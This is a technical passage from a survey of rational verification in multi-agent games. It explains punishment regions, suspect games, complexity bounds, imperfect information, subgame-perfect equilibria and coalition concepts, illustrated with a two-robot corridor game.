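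This half of the proof also shows how to construct the strategies. When the procedure returns "yes", it has already found a run and a punishment strategy for each loser, and it combines them as above. The construction ignores any harm that punishment does to the agents who carry it out. In the corridor game, a robot may threaten to keep going even if this leads to a crash that ends its own deliveries.

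### The corridor game

In the corridor game, each robot can punish the other from every state by always going. The calculation for "infinitely often" goals confirms this. Agent 1 cannot force another visit to d1 from any state, so X is empty after one round and Pun₁ contains all four states. By symmetry, Pun₂ does too.

The procedure therefore deletes nothing, whichever set W it chooses. When W is empty, the search in step 5 does not require any agent to succeed and covers every run of the system, so A-Nash and ordinary model checking always give the same answer on this game.

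Now give each robot a third action, *detour*, which takes it along a longer route where it always delivers and never meets the other robot. A new state b records rounds in which both robots deliver. The statement d1 is true in states d1 and b, and d2 is true in states d2 and b. The new action has these results in every state except c, which still has no way out:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Next state |
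|--|--|--|
| detour | wait | d1 |
| wait | detour | d2 |
| detour | go | b |
| go | detour | b |
| detour | detour | b |

Agent 1 can now force a delivery in the next round from idle, d1, d2 and b, but not from c. The calculation therefore removes c from X in its first iteration and nothing in its second, so Pun₁ = {c}. By symmetry, Pun₂ = {c}.

If W leaves out either agent, the procedure deletes every state except c, including the initial state, so the search cannot start. For W = {1, 2}, the only remaining choice, the procedure deletes no states, but both goals must hold. A run on which both robots deliver infinitely often satisfies the cooperation property by definition and can never enter c, so both properties hold in every equilibrium. The profile in which both robots always take the detour is an equilibrium, so the properties do not hold vacuously. An ordinary model checker would reject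 both properties, because the robots can still crash in the first round.

If only one robot has a detour, the safety property holds and the cooperation property fails. When that robot is agent 1, Pun₁ is still {c}, but agent 1 can punish agent 2 from every state by always going. Every equilibrium must then satisfy agent 1's goal, so none leads to a crash. The cooperation property fails because agent 1 can go forever while agent 2 waits.

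In these variants, the procedure deletes either nothing or everything that matters. Suppose instead that only agent 1 can take a detour, only from d1, and that the detour leads back to d1 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 then needs only one successful trip through the corridor to secure its goal, and Pun₁ = {idle, d2, c}. To look for equilibria in which agent 1 loses, the procedure deletes d1 and every joint action in idle or d2 in which agent 2 waits. It therefore deletes the action in which both robots wait in idle. That action leads back to idle, which is in Pun₁, but agent 1 could have gone instead and delivered forever. Waiting forever is therefore no longer an equilibrium run. The run that crashes in the first round is still an equilibrium, because agent 2 goes in that round and agent 1's only alternative leads to d2.

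### One automaton for all equilibrium runs

The same characterisation supports a method that doesn't compute punishment regions separately. *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2020) builds a single automaton that accepts exactly the equilibrium runs of a game. An agent in these games achieves its goal if some finite prefix of the run satisfies it.

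For each loser j, the check starts with an automaton that accepts trees rather than runs. Each tree contains every run that can occur when the coalition follows one successful strategy against j, with a branch for each way j might play. The check converts this automaton into one that accepts each run that is a branch of such a tree. For each possible set of winners, it intersects the run automata for all the losers with automata for the winners' goals, and it then takes the union over all sets of winners. The answer to E-Nash is yes exactly when the resulting automaton and the one for φ accept a common run.

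For A-Nash, Gutierrez and colleagues take the complement of φ's automaton, which accepts exactly the runs that the original rejects. An automaton for ¬φ would not work, because a run satisfies a formula if any of its finite openings does, so the same run can satisfy both φ and ¬φ. For example, if φ says that p is true at the end of the opening, and p alternates between true and false along the run, some openings satisfy φ and others satisfy ¬φ. In LTL, the answer to A-Nash for φ is the opposite of the answer to E-Nash for ¬φ, but this rule fails for goals judged on finite openings.

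### Two added agents

E-Nash reduces to Non-Emptiness through the enlarged game H, in which two extra agents first play the bit-matching game. Punishment regions explain why this works. Each extra agent can secure its goal in the first round by its choice of bit, so no joint action in the initial state is punishing-secure for either of them. The procedure can therefore succeed only if it places both among the winners, and both achieve their goals only if φ holds.

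The reduction is mainly of theoretical use. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that it is easier to add φ to the final search, as in step 5.

Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, use a related device to ask whether some equilibrium gives a player A at least a required payoff. Before the game starts, A and another player B each choose a bit. If the bits differ, the game begins, and if they match, play enters a state it can never leave. That state gives A exactly the required payoff, while B prefers any course of the game to it. No equilibrium can lead to that state, because B would flip its bit to start the game. An equilibrium also cannot give A less than the required payoff, because A would then flip its own bit to reach that state. The device can only impose minimum payoffs, so it cannot be used to ask whether A does badly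 in some equilibrium.

### When nobody can see who deviated

The agents can set the flag to j only if they know that j deviated. In the games of Gutierrez and colleagues, they know this because each strategy receives the full joint action as input after every round. Bouyer and colleagues instead assume that strategies depend only on the states visited so far. They consider this realistic for distributed systems, whose components may see only the effects of one another's actions. Under this assumption, the agents can tell from an unexpected state that somebody deviated, but not necessarily who.

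An invented example shows that this can change the answer. Agents 1 and 2 each decide once, simultaneously, whether to press a button. If neither does, the system stays in the state *calm* forever. If at least one does, the system enters the state *alarm*, where agent 3 permanently opens either door 1 or door 2. Agent 1 wants door 1 to open, agent 2 wants door 2 to open, and agent 3 does not care.

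If agent 3 can see who pressed, it can threaten to open the door the culprit does not want. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 then gains by pressing alone, so staying calm is an equilibrium run. If agent 3 sees only the alarm, it must open the same door whoever pressed. The agent who wants that door gains by pressing, so staying calm is no longer an equilibrium run. The property F alarm therefore passes A-Nash if agents see only states, and fails if they see actions.

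Separate punishment regions cannot detect this problem. The state *alarm* belongs to both Pun₁ and Pun₂, since agent 3 can punish either agent, but it cannot punish both with the same door. Bouyer and colleagues therefore replace the separate parity games with a single *suspect game* between two new players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a given run π comes from an equilibrium, and Adam tries to refute her. A position (s, P) consists of a state and a set of suspects, which at first contains all the agents. Play proceeds as follows:

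1. Eve proposes a joint action m for all the agents.
2. Adam chooses the next state s′. He obeys Eve if s′ is the state to which m leads.
3. The new set of suspects contains those agents in P that could have caused the move to s′ by changing only their own action in m.

If Adam obeys, all the suspects remain suspects, because any of them might still deviate later. If he picks a state that no single deviation could produce, no suspects remain and Eve wins. Otherwise the set of suspects can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if none of the remaining suspects prefers the resulting run to π.

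In the alarm example, Eve proposes that neither agent presses. Adam moves to *alarm*. Agent 3 could not have caused the alarm, so only agents 1 and 2 remain suspects. Whichever door Eve then has agent 3 open, one of the two suspects gets what it wanted, so Adam wins.

Bouyer and colleagues prove that π is an equilibrium run if and only if Eve can propose actions that produce π when Adam always obeys, and can still win from every point at which he might stop obeying. The corridor game has the same equilibrium runs under both assumptions, because any unexpected state identifies the agent responsible. For example, if the plan was for agent 1 to go alone, agent 1 must have waited if the next state is idle, and agent 2 must have gone if it is c.

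An agent can be a suspect after a deviation only if it had at least two actions to choose from. A set of k suspects therefore requires at least 2ᵏ entries in a transition table that lists every joint action. Bouyer and colleagues use this to show that, even with the sets of suspects included, the number of reachable positions is polynomial in the size of the original game.

When every agent wants to visit certain states infinitely often, the algorithm does not need to try each set of winners in turn. It starts with the whole graph and determines which agents would win and lose if a run visited every state infinitely often. It then computes where Eve can win against the losers, deletes the states and moves outside this region, splits the rest into strongly connected components, and repeats the process on each component. Moving to a smaller component can add losers but never remove them, so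 Eve's task never gets easier and the algorithm never has to restore a deleted state.

Strategies that depend only on states also cause a problem for model checkers, which often simplify a system by merging states that have the same basic statements and the same possible futures. The simplified system is *bisimilar* to the original, meaning that each can match every step of the other. The two satisfy the same temporal formulas, but they may have different equilibria. In the alarm example, we could split *alarm* into two states that differ only in whether agent 1 pressed. Agent 3 could then tell from the state which agent had deviated from the calm run, and staying calm would be an equilibrium run again. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) gives two bisimilar three-player games where, if strategies depend only on states, one game has a Nash equilibrium and the other has none.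 Strategies that take the joint action as input avoid this problem, which is partly why Gutierrez and colleagues use them.

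## What the check costs, and where no algorithm exists

The procedure for E-Nash always terminates, but with LTL goals its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals, and no algorithm can avoid this. The check takes much less computation when the goals are simpler. For some other changes to the model, such as hiding part of the system from the agents, no general algorithm exists.

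### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs on the worst input of length n.

| Class | What an algorithm needs |
|--|--|
| P | time polynomial in n, such as n² |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes" |
| coNP | polynomial time to check a proposed proof that the answer is "no" |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, however long it takes |
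| EXPTIME | time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p |
| 2EXPTIME | time 2^(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p |

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, which lies inside 2EXPTIME. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the correct answer on every input.

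Ordinary LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, but E-Nash, A-Nash and Non-Emptiness with LTL goals are all 2EXPTIME-complete, so their worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially. For n = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits.

### Why LTL goals are so expensive

The problem is already 2EXPTIME-hard for two agents with opposite goals. Deciding whether one player can force a formula ψ against an opponent is the graph version of LTL synthesis, and it is 2EXPTIME-complete.

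The two-player game becomes a rational verification problem if agent 1 has the goal ψ, agent 2 has the goal ¬ψ, and we ask whether some equilibrium satisfies ψ (E-Nash). If agent 1 has a strategy that forces ψ, it forms an equilibrium with any strategy of agent 2, because agent 2 cannot achieve ¬ψ against it. Conversely, in any equilibrium where ψ holds, agent 2 misses its goal and cannot achieve it by changing strategy, so agent 1's strategy forces ψ. An algorithm for E-Nash therefore also solves the two-player game. A-Nash for ¬ψ has the opposite answer, so it is equally hard. Non-Emptiness is as hard as E-Nash because E-Nash reduces to it through the enlarged game H.

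In the procedure itself, the doubly exponential blowup comes from translating goals into deterministic automata. Suppose an agent receives a stream of n-bit codes, followed by a request for one n-bit code, and its goal is that the requested code appeared earlier in the stream. A short LTL formula can express this by requiring some earlier code to match the request in each of its n bits. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which code will be requested and store only that one, so about 2ⁿ states are enough. A deterministic automaton has to record the set of all codes seen so far. It needs a different state for each set, because for any two sets, some code is in one but not the other, and a request for that code would satisfy the goal in only one case. There are 2ⁿ possible codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets, so the automaton needs at least that many states.

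Suppose a game has 100 states and three agents, each with a goal of this kind about its own stream of 3-bit codes. Each automaton needs at least 2⁸ = 256 states, so the product can have 100 × 256³, or about 1.7 billion. Doubling the game states doubles this figure, but adding a fourth agent multiplies it by 256. With 4-bit codes, each automaton needs at least 65,536 states, and the product for three agents can have about 28 quadrillion.

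The running time is thus polynomial in the number of game states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. An extra agent doubles the number of sets of winners that the procedure may have to try. The designer's property φ takes less time to handle than a goal of the same length, because the procedure uses it only in the final search for a path. No agent can interfere with that search, so a nondeterministic automaton of singly exponential size is enough for φ.

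These figures assume that the input lists every state of the game, but a program is usually far shorter than its state graph. In *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge model a ring of processes that pass around a token giving access to a shared resource. Each process controls two true-or-false variables, so three processes have up to 64 joint states and twenty have up to about a trillion. With LTL goals, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete whether the input is a program or a full list of states, because the goals account for most of the complexity. For simpler goals, a bound polynomial in the number of states can still be exponential in the length of the program.

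### Simpler goals and properties

Gutierrez and colleagues consider two kinds of goals that don't require large automata. One is the GR(1) goal, which requires the θ conditions to recur forever if the ψ conditions do. The other is the mean-payoff goal, where each state s gives agent i a whole-number reward wᵢ(s), and the agent tries to maximise its average reward in the long run:

payoffᵢ = lim inf, as T → ∞, of (wᵢ(s₀) + … + wᵢ(s_{T−1})) / T.

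The lower limit (lim inf) ensures that the payoff exists even when the average never settles down. The cost depends on both the agents' goals and the language of the property φ:

| Agents' goals | Property φ | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|--|--|--|--|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
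| mean-payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
| mean-payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | in coNP |

GR(1) goals make the product smaller because two counters replace each goal's automaton. If each of the three agents in the calculation above had a GR(1) goal with two conditions on each side, its counters would have 3 × 3 = 9 combined values, and the product would have 100 × 9³ = 72,900 states instead of 1.7 billion. The punishment regions can also be computed in polynomial time, because each requires solving a game with a single Streett pair. The method that Gutierrez and colleagues use takes time of order e·v^(k+1)·k·k! for k pairs on a graph with v states and e edges, which is polynomial for k = 1. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) notes that deciding such games is coNP-complete when the number of pairs is unlimited.

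When φ is an LTL formula, most of the remaining computation is in the final search, which is ordinary LTL model checking. The procedure may need to repeat this search for every set of winners, but it can reuse the same memory each time, so it stays within PSPACE. No method can do fundamentally better, because rational verification includes model checking as a special case. If every agent's goal is "true", every run that eventually repeats is an equilibrium run, and E-Nash for ¬φ amounts to checking whether some run violates φ.

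When φ is also a GR(1) formula, the final search needs only one Streett pair for φ and one for each winner, and takes time polynomial in the size of the product. A-Nash requires a search for ¬φ, which is usually not a GR(1) formula. ¬φ holds if all the ψ conditions of φ occur infinitely often while some θ condition eventually stops occurring. Streett pairs can express this for any particular θ, so running the search once for each θ is enough.

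Gutierrez and colleagues call this case fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents, but their bound is weaker than the term normally implies. The product can have |St|·|γ|ᴺ states, where |St| is the number of game states, |γ| the size of the goals and N the number of agents. Because N is an exponent, the bound is polynomial only if N is fixed. With ten agents instead of three, the product in the example grows from 72,900 states to about 350 billion.

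For mean-payoff goals, a punishment value replaces the punishment region. The value punᵢ(s) is the highest average that agent i can secure from state s when all the others work against it. A run is an equilibrium run if and only if there is a threshold zᵢ for each agent i that satisfies two conditions:

- at every step of the run, no change in agent i's action alone leads to a state where punᵢ is above zᵢ;
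- agent i's payoff on the run is at least zᵢ.

Each agent's threshold can be chosen from that agent's punishment values, so there are at most |St| candidates per agent. An NP algorithm guesses the thresholds, deletes the states and joint actions that violate the first condition, and looks for a run that satisfies the second condition and φ.

If φ is a GR(1) formula, linear programming can do this last step. The program has one variable xₑ for each edge e of the graph, representing how often the repeating part of the run uses that edge. Its constraints require that the run enters and leaves each state equally often, and that each agent's total reward is not negative after subtracting zᵢ at every step. Further constraints ensure φ, either by excluding all states where some chosen ψ condition holds or by including, for every θ condition, at least one state where it holds. Such programs can be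 solved in polynomial time, so the problem is hard because of the number of possible thresholds.

A designer may also want to know whether some equilibrium is good for the agents as a group. Gutierrez and colleagues add an agent whose reward in each state is the sum of the others' rewards. This agent cannot influence the game, so adding it leaves the equilibria unchanged. A minimum total payoff can then be checked as one more condition on the new agent's average reward. The problem remains PSPACE-complete for LTL properties and NP-complete for GR(1) properties, whether the minimum applies to the total payoff or to the payoff of the worst-off agent.

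### Which lower bounds are certain

The lower bound for LTL goals does not depend on any unproved assumption, and would hold even if P equaled NP or PSPACE. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in 2EXPTIME have no exponential-time algorithm. A polynomial-time algorithm can translate each of them into E-Nash with LTL goals, which is 2EXPTIME-complete, so E-Nash with LTL goals has no exponential-time algorithm either. This is a worst-case bound, and particular games can be much easier.

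The NP-complete and coNP-complete cases lack polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, and the PSPACE-complete cases only if P ≠ PSPACE. Almost all researchers expect both inequalities to hold, but nobody has proved either. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this problem a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP.

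The complexity of the two-player games behind the punishment calculations has long been less certain. Parity games and mean-payoff games belong to both NP and coNP, which suggests that they are not complete for either, but no polynomial-time algorithm was known for them. In October 2026, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) still listed a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games as a major open problem. The same month, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave an algorithm that solves both kinds of game in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows only like a power of log n. OpenAI released other quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games at about the same time.

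In *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, Lu, Xiao and Fang proved in November 2026 that mean-payoff games without chance can be solved in polynomial time. For a graph of size M with k states where chance decides the next move, their algorithm uses M^O(2ᵏ) arithmetic operations. This number is polynomial in M for every fixed k, including k = 0, and does not depend on how large the rewards are.

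Parity games therefore have a polynomial-time algorithm too, by a standard translation. In a parity game with v states and highest priority d, give each state of priority p the reward (−1)ᵖ·v^(d−p). On any loop that visits no state twice, the reward for the smallest priority outweighs all the others combined, so the average is positive exactly when that priority is even. Both players have optimal memoryless strategies, which always lead to such a loop, so the player who wins the parity game is the one who can force an average of the right sign.

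This helps with mean-payoff goals, because the punishment values now take polynomial time to compute, but not with LTL goals, because the parity games are still doubly exponentially large. For a fixed number of agents N, mean-payoff goals give at most |St|ᴺ combinations of thresholds, and each requires only a few linear programs when φ is a GR(1) formula. The whole check is then polynomial for fixed N, but it remains NP-complete when N can grow. The same applies to agents whose goals are parity conditions on the game's own states, since a fixed N also limits the number of sets of winners.

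### Parity, energy and discounted goals

Brice and colleagues classify their question about a Leader with a given program by the kind of goal in turn-based games. For Nash equilibria they obtain the following results:

| Goal | What the agent wants | Complexity |
|--|--|--|
| parity | the smallest priority that recurs forever is even | coNP-complete |
| quantitative reachability | to reach a target set as early as possible | coNP-complete |
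| mean-payoff | a high long-run average reward | coNP-complete |
| energy | a store that never falls below zero | undecidable |
| discounted sum | a high total reward, with later rewards counting for less | at least as hard as an unsolved problem |

The coNP result for parity goals is consistent with the 2EXPTIME result for LTL goals because a parity input already gives the priorities, whereas an LTL goal must first go through the slow translation. A "no" answer has a short proof because, if the Leader loses in some equilibrium, it also loses in one whose run has a simple form. An algorithm can guess this run and quickly check that no agent would gain by deviating from it.

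Some goals are easier still to check. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) reviews results on how hard it is to decide whether a turn-based game has an equilibrium in which a chosen group of agents wins. The problem is NP-complete if each agent wants to reach a set of states, to stay inside one, or to stay inside one from some point on. It takes only polynomial time if each agent wants to visit a set infinitely often, as the robots in the corridor game do.

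In an energy game, each move adds a positive or negative amount to each agent's store of some resource, such as fuel or money. Each store starts at zero, and an agent achieves its goal if its store never becomes negative. A store can hold an arbitrarily large number, and Brice and colleagues use this to imitate a two-counter machine. This is a simple program that can add 1 to either of its two counters, subtract 1 from either, and choose its next step according to whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it eventually halts.

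Their game has two agents for each counter, whose stores both equal the counter's value, and a fifth agent called Witness. A run could misrepresent the machine by following the wrong branch when a counter is tested:

- If the run treats an empty counter as positive, the next subtraction makes the stores negative. One of the counter's agents loses, and it would have gained by staying at the start.
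- If the run treats a positive counter as zero, the counter's other agent gains by leaving the run at that point.

The incentives therefore rule out false simulations, and Witness wins in every equilibrium if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check this property would solve the halting problem.

For energy goals, an algorithm can still detect every incorrect program. If some equilibrium makes the Leader lose, there is also one with finite memory, and a search through all finite-memory profiles will eventually find it. If no such equilibrium exists, the search may run forever, and no algorithm can certify every correct program.

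With discounted sums, the reward at step k counts only λᵏ times its value, for some fraction λ between 0 and 1. Verification is then at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem: given rational numbers λ, a, b and t, is there an infinite sequence u₀, u₁, u₂, … of a's and b's such that

u₀ + λu₁ + λ²u₂ + … = t?

For λ = 1/2, a = 0 and b = 1, the answer is "yes" for every t from 0 to 2, because every such number has a binary expansion. For λ = 2/5 with the same a and b, at most one choice is possible at each step, because a 1 at any step contributes more than all later terms combined. Subtracting the chosen term and dividing by λ gives the target for the rest of the sequence. If this target moves out of range, the answer is "no". If a target repeats while still in range, the answer is "yes", but the denominators can keep growing, so the targets may never repeat.

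Brice and colleagues build this problem into a game in which two agents receive opposite payoffs from the same sequence of a's and b's. One can leave early for a payoff equivalent to t, and the other for a payoff equivalent to −t. Both are willing to stay only if the sequence sums to exactly t, so deciding whether an equilibrium exists in which both stay solves the target problem. In his thesis, posted in May 2026, Brice still describes the target problem as a long-standing open question.

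If every equilibrium gives the Leader more than the threshold, a finite search can confirm it, because later rewards matter less and less and any profitable deviation shows up within a finite part of the game. If the program fails to guarantee that payoff, the search may never end. This is the reverse of the energy case. Allowing chance and randomised strategies produces further undecidable cases.

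Checking a single profile is much easier than checking all equilibria. To test a profile of finite-state strategies, Brice and colleagues run two copies of the game side by side. All agents follow the profile in the first copy, while one agent may deviate in the second. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no deviation gives that agent a higher payoff than it gets in the first copy. For deterministic profiles, this check takes polynomial time for all five kinds of goal, including energy goals.

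### Agents that see only part of the system

So far, every agent has been able to observe the whole state. Under imperfect information, an agent's strategy can depend only on what it observes, and rational verification with LTL goals becomes undecidable for three or more agents. Gutierrez and colleagues note that this holds whether the input is a compact program or an explicit state graph.

The reason is that agents with different information can be made to simulate a computer, an idea that goes back to work by Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner in 1990 on the synthesis of distributed systems. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share the goal ψ, and agent 3 has the goal ¬ψ. As in the two-agent case, E-Nash for ψ is the question of whether agents 1 and 2 have strategies that force ψ against everything agent 3 might do. Agent 3 sends signals to each of them separately, and neither can see the other's signals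 or output. After each signal, an agent must write out a snapshot of a fixed computer program's memory, one symbol at a time. The goal ψ requires that:

- each agent's first snapshot shows the program's starting state;
- if both agents have received the same number of signals, they write the same snapshot;
- if agent 2 is one signal ahead, its snapshot shows the program one step after agent 1's.

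Neither agent knows how many signals the other has received, so each agent's snapshot must be correct in either case. To be sure of meeting these conditions, both must write the program's true k-th snapshot after their k-th signal. LTL can express the comparisons because one step of a simple computer changes its memory in only one place. Now let ψ also require that the snapshots eventually show the program halting if agent 3 keeps sending signals. Agents 1 and 2 can then force ψ exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

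If the agents could see each other's signals, they would know which comparison applied and could choose their snapshots to fit it, without simulating the program. With only two agents, the coalition that punishes a deviator has just one member, so there are no differences in information within it. An algorithm can then track the set of states that agent considers possible, and the problem is decidable again.

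The undecidable case covers many real agents. A delivery robot, for example, may know its own position and what its sensors detect, but not the positions or past observations of every other robot. For such systems, an algorithm can still check whether a given profile of finite-state strategies is an equilibrium. The game and the other agents' strategies are deterministic, so each deviation produces one predictable run, and the algorithm only has to search the possible runs for one that satisfies the deviator's goal.

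An algorithm can list all finite-state profiles and check each one, eventually finding an equilibrium in which the robots crash if there is one. No algorithm can confirm in every case that there is none, and a designer needs that confirmation to establish that a safety property holds in every equilibrium. A fixed limit on each agent's memory makes the problem decidable, because it leaves only finitely many profiles to check. A passed check then covers only equilibria within that limit, and an agent with more memory might take part in an equilibrium that violates the property.

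## How the answer depends on preferences and on the equilibrium concept

In the corridor game, each robot's only goal so far has been to deliver infinitely often. A robot that will never deliver again loses nothing by crashing, which is why the safety property G ¬c failed A-Nash. The robot's owner would probably mind a crash, and describing preferences in slightly more detail changes the answer.

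### Grading the outcomes

Suppose robot i grades each run as follows:

| Grade | Run |
|--|--|
| 0 | the robots crash |
| 1 | no crash, but robot i delivers only finitely often |
| 2 | robot i delivers infinitely often |

Each robot prefers a higher grade to a lower one.

No pure equilibrium of this game contains a crash. The robots crash only if both go in the same round, so a robot that always waits gets at least grade 1 whatever the other does. Each robot must therefore get at least grade 1 in every equilibrium, while a crash gives both robots 0. Both robots always going is no longer an equilibrium, because either robot could gain by waiting.

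Other bad equilibria remain. If agent 2 always goes and agent 1 always waits, agent 1 starves and gets grade 1, but if it ever went, the two would crash and it would get grade 0. Both agents can also wait forever, each threatening to go in every round once the other has gone. An agent that deviates makes one delivery and then must either wait, for grade 1, or crash, for grade 0.

This threat works for every crash-free run that eventually repeats, because a robot that leaves the plan can never get more than grade 1 afterwards. Checking A-Nash for a formula φ is therefore equivalent to ordinary model checking of G ¬c → φ. The cooperation property still fails, but the safety property now passes, and not vacuously, since taking turns is still an equilibrium.

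Only the order of the grades matters here, because no robot has to weigh the size of a gain or loss against its probability. Grades of 0, 1 and 100 would give the same equilibria.

Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, study turn-based games with preferences of this kind. Each agent has a finite set of payoffs, a preference relation over them, and an automaton for each payoff that recognises the runs with that payoff. The relation can rank goals by priority, as the robots' grades do by putting "no crash" first and "deliver forever" second.

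An agent's preference relation need not be an order. Suppose a single agent chooses once between a and b, and prefers a to b but also b to a. Whichever it chooses, it prefers the other, so the game has no equilibrium and every formula holds vacuously in A-Nash. But if every agent's preferences form a strict partial order, these turn-based games always have a Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives each agent at least a required payoff is EXPTIME-complete in general, and PSPACE-complete if the number of payoffs per agent is fixed.

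### Threats an agent would not carry out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would hurt the agent making it if carried out. In an invented example, agent 1 either asks for access to a resource or stays out. If it stays out, nothing more happens. If it asks, agent 2 either yields or blocks, and that decision is final. Agent 1's goal is F yield and agent 2's is G ¬block.

Suppose agent 1 stays out and agent 2 plans to block if asked. Agent 2 achieves its goal because it never actually blocks. Agent 1 misses its goal, but asking would only lead to a block. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so F yield does not hold in every Nash equilibrium and fails A-Nash.

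Yet if agent 1 did ask, agent 2 would satisfy its goal by yielding and violate it by blocking. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It is a profile σ such that, after every possible history h, including those σ does not produce, the rest of σ is a Nash equilibrium of the game that continues from h. Each agent's goal still applies to the whole run, including h.

In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, agent 2 yields if agent 1 asks. Agent 1 can therefore achieve its goal by asking, so it must ask. Hence F yield holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, and at least one such equilibrium exists.

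Subgame perfection removes a threat only if carrying it out would leave the agent worse off. If agent 2's goal were never to be asked, that goal would already have failed once agent 1 asked, so agent 2 would be indifferent between yielding and blocking, and its threat would survive. Threats also survive in the original corridor game with yes-or-no goals. The profile in which both robots always go is subgame-perfect because, after any history without a crash, neither robot can deliver while the other keeps going, and after a crash nothing either robot does matters.

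### Finding subgame-perfect equilibria

The punishment regions used for Nash equilibria assume that the other agents will do anything to stop a deviator. For subgame perfection, an algorithm must also check whether those agents would be willing to punish. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) reviews a method that checks this by labelling each state with the lowest payoff that the agent moving there would accept. The method applies to a large class of turn-based games in which payoffs do not depend on any finite initial part of the run.

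The method starts with labels that demand nothing and repeatedly updates them. The new label of a state is the payoff its owner can secure there, given that the other agents may use only plans that could still give each of them its current label. In the threat example, with payoff 1 for a goal achieved and 0 for a goal missed, the labels develop as follows:

| Update | Agent 1, before asking | Agent 2, after being asked |
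|--|--|--|
| first | 0 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 1 |
| third | 1 | 1 |

In the first update, agent 2 may still block, so agent 1 cannot secure anything. Agent 2 can secure 1 by yielding. The second update rules out blocking, because blocking would give agent 2 less than its label of 1, so agent 1 can now secure 1 by asking. The labels then stop changing.

The labels after the first update describe the Nash equilibria. A run is a Nash equilibrium run if, at every state it visits, the state's owner gets a payoff of at least the state's label. The final labels describe the subgame-perfect equilibria in the same way. Staying out gives agent 1 a payoff of 0, which meets its first label but not its second.

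With mean-payoff goals, the updates may continue forever. The algorithm then guesses a labelling, checks that another update would leave it unchanged, and looks for a run that meets it.

Whether verification is harder under subgame perfection than under Nash equilibrium depends on the agents' goals. Brice and colleagues show that checking a given Leader program against all responses is coNP-complete for parity and mean-payoff goals, whether the responses are Nash or subgame-perfect. For agents that want to reach a target as early as possible, moving to subgame perfection raises the complexity from coNP-complete to PSPACE-complete. With energy goals, both versions are undecidable. Searching through finite-memory profiles still detects every incorrect program under Nash equilibrium, but it can miss a violation under subgame perfection. Brice and colleagues give a game in which one player can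 lose, but only in a subgame-perfect equilibrium that needs infinite memory to track another player's energy level.

For graded preferences, Bruyère and colleagues prove that the question about required payoffs is EXPTIME-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria, even when each agent has only three payoffs. Their algorithm turns the question into a game between two new players, Prover and Challenger. Prover announces a payoff for every agent and proposes a run one move at a time. Challenger either accepts each move or makes the agent whose move it is deviate. After a deviation, Prover announces new payoffs, which must not be better for the deviating agent than the previous ones. If the deviations eventually stop, Prover wins when the run gives the agents the payoffs last announced. If a single agent deviates infinitely often, Prover wins unless that agent gets a payoff it prefers to those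 announced for it along the way.

### Coalitions

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. When both robots always go, neither can improve its outcome alone, but both would do better if they switched together to taking turns. A strong equilibrium is a profile σ for which no coalition C has a joint strategy that makes every member of C better off while all other agents keep to σ. A single agent counts as a coalition, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

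In the corridor game with yes-or-no goals, a profile in which both robots miss their goals is never a strong equilibrium. So at least one robot must deliver forever, which rules out a crash, and the safety property holds in every strong equilibrium. The cooperation property still fails, because if agent 2 always goes and agent 1 always waits, agent 2 already meets its goal and would gain nothing by joining a coalition.

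This definition can exclude fewer profiles than one might expect. In their paper on goals over finite traces, Gutierrez and colleagues describe a game in which agent 1 sets p and wants q to be true, while agent 2 sets q and wants p to be true. Every profile is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can affect its own goal. They conclude that only the outcomes in which both agents succeed remain stable once the agents can deviate together. By their own definition, however, a profile that makes p true and q false is also a strong equilibrium, because agent 2 is already satisfied and agent 1 can do nothing alone. The definition excludes only the profiles in which both agents fail.

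Strong equilibrium assumes that the remaining agents do not react when a coalition deviates. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, find this implausible when agents can cooperate. They assume that agents can make binding agreements through some mechanism outside the model, and they use a concept from cooperative game theory called the core. A coalition C has a beneficial deviation from σ if two conditions hold:

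- every member of C misses its goal under σ;
- C has a joint strategy that achieves the goals of all its members, whatever the other agents do.

The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

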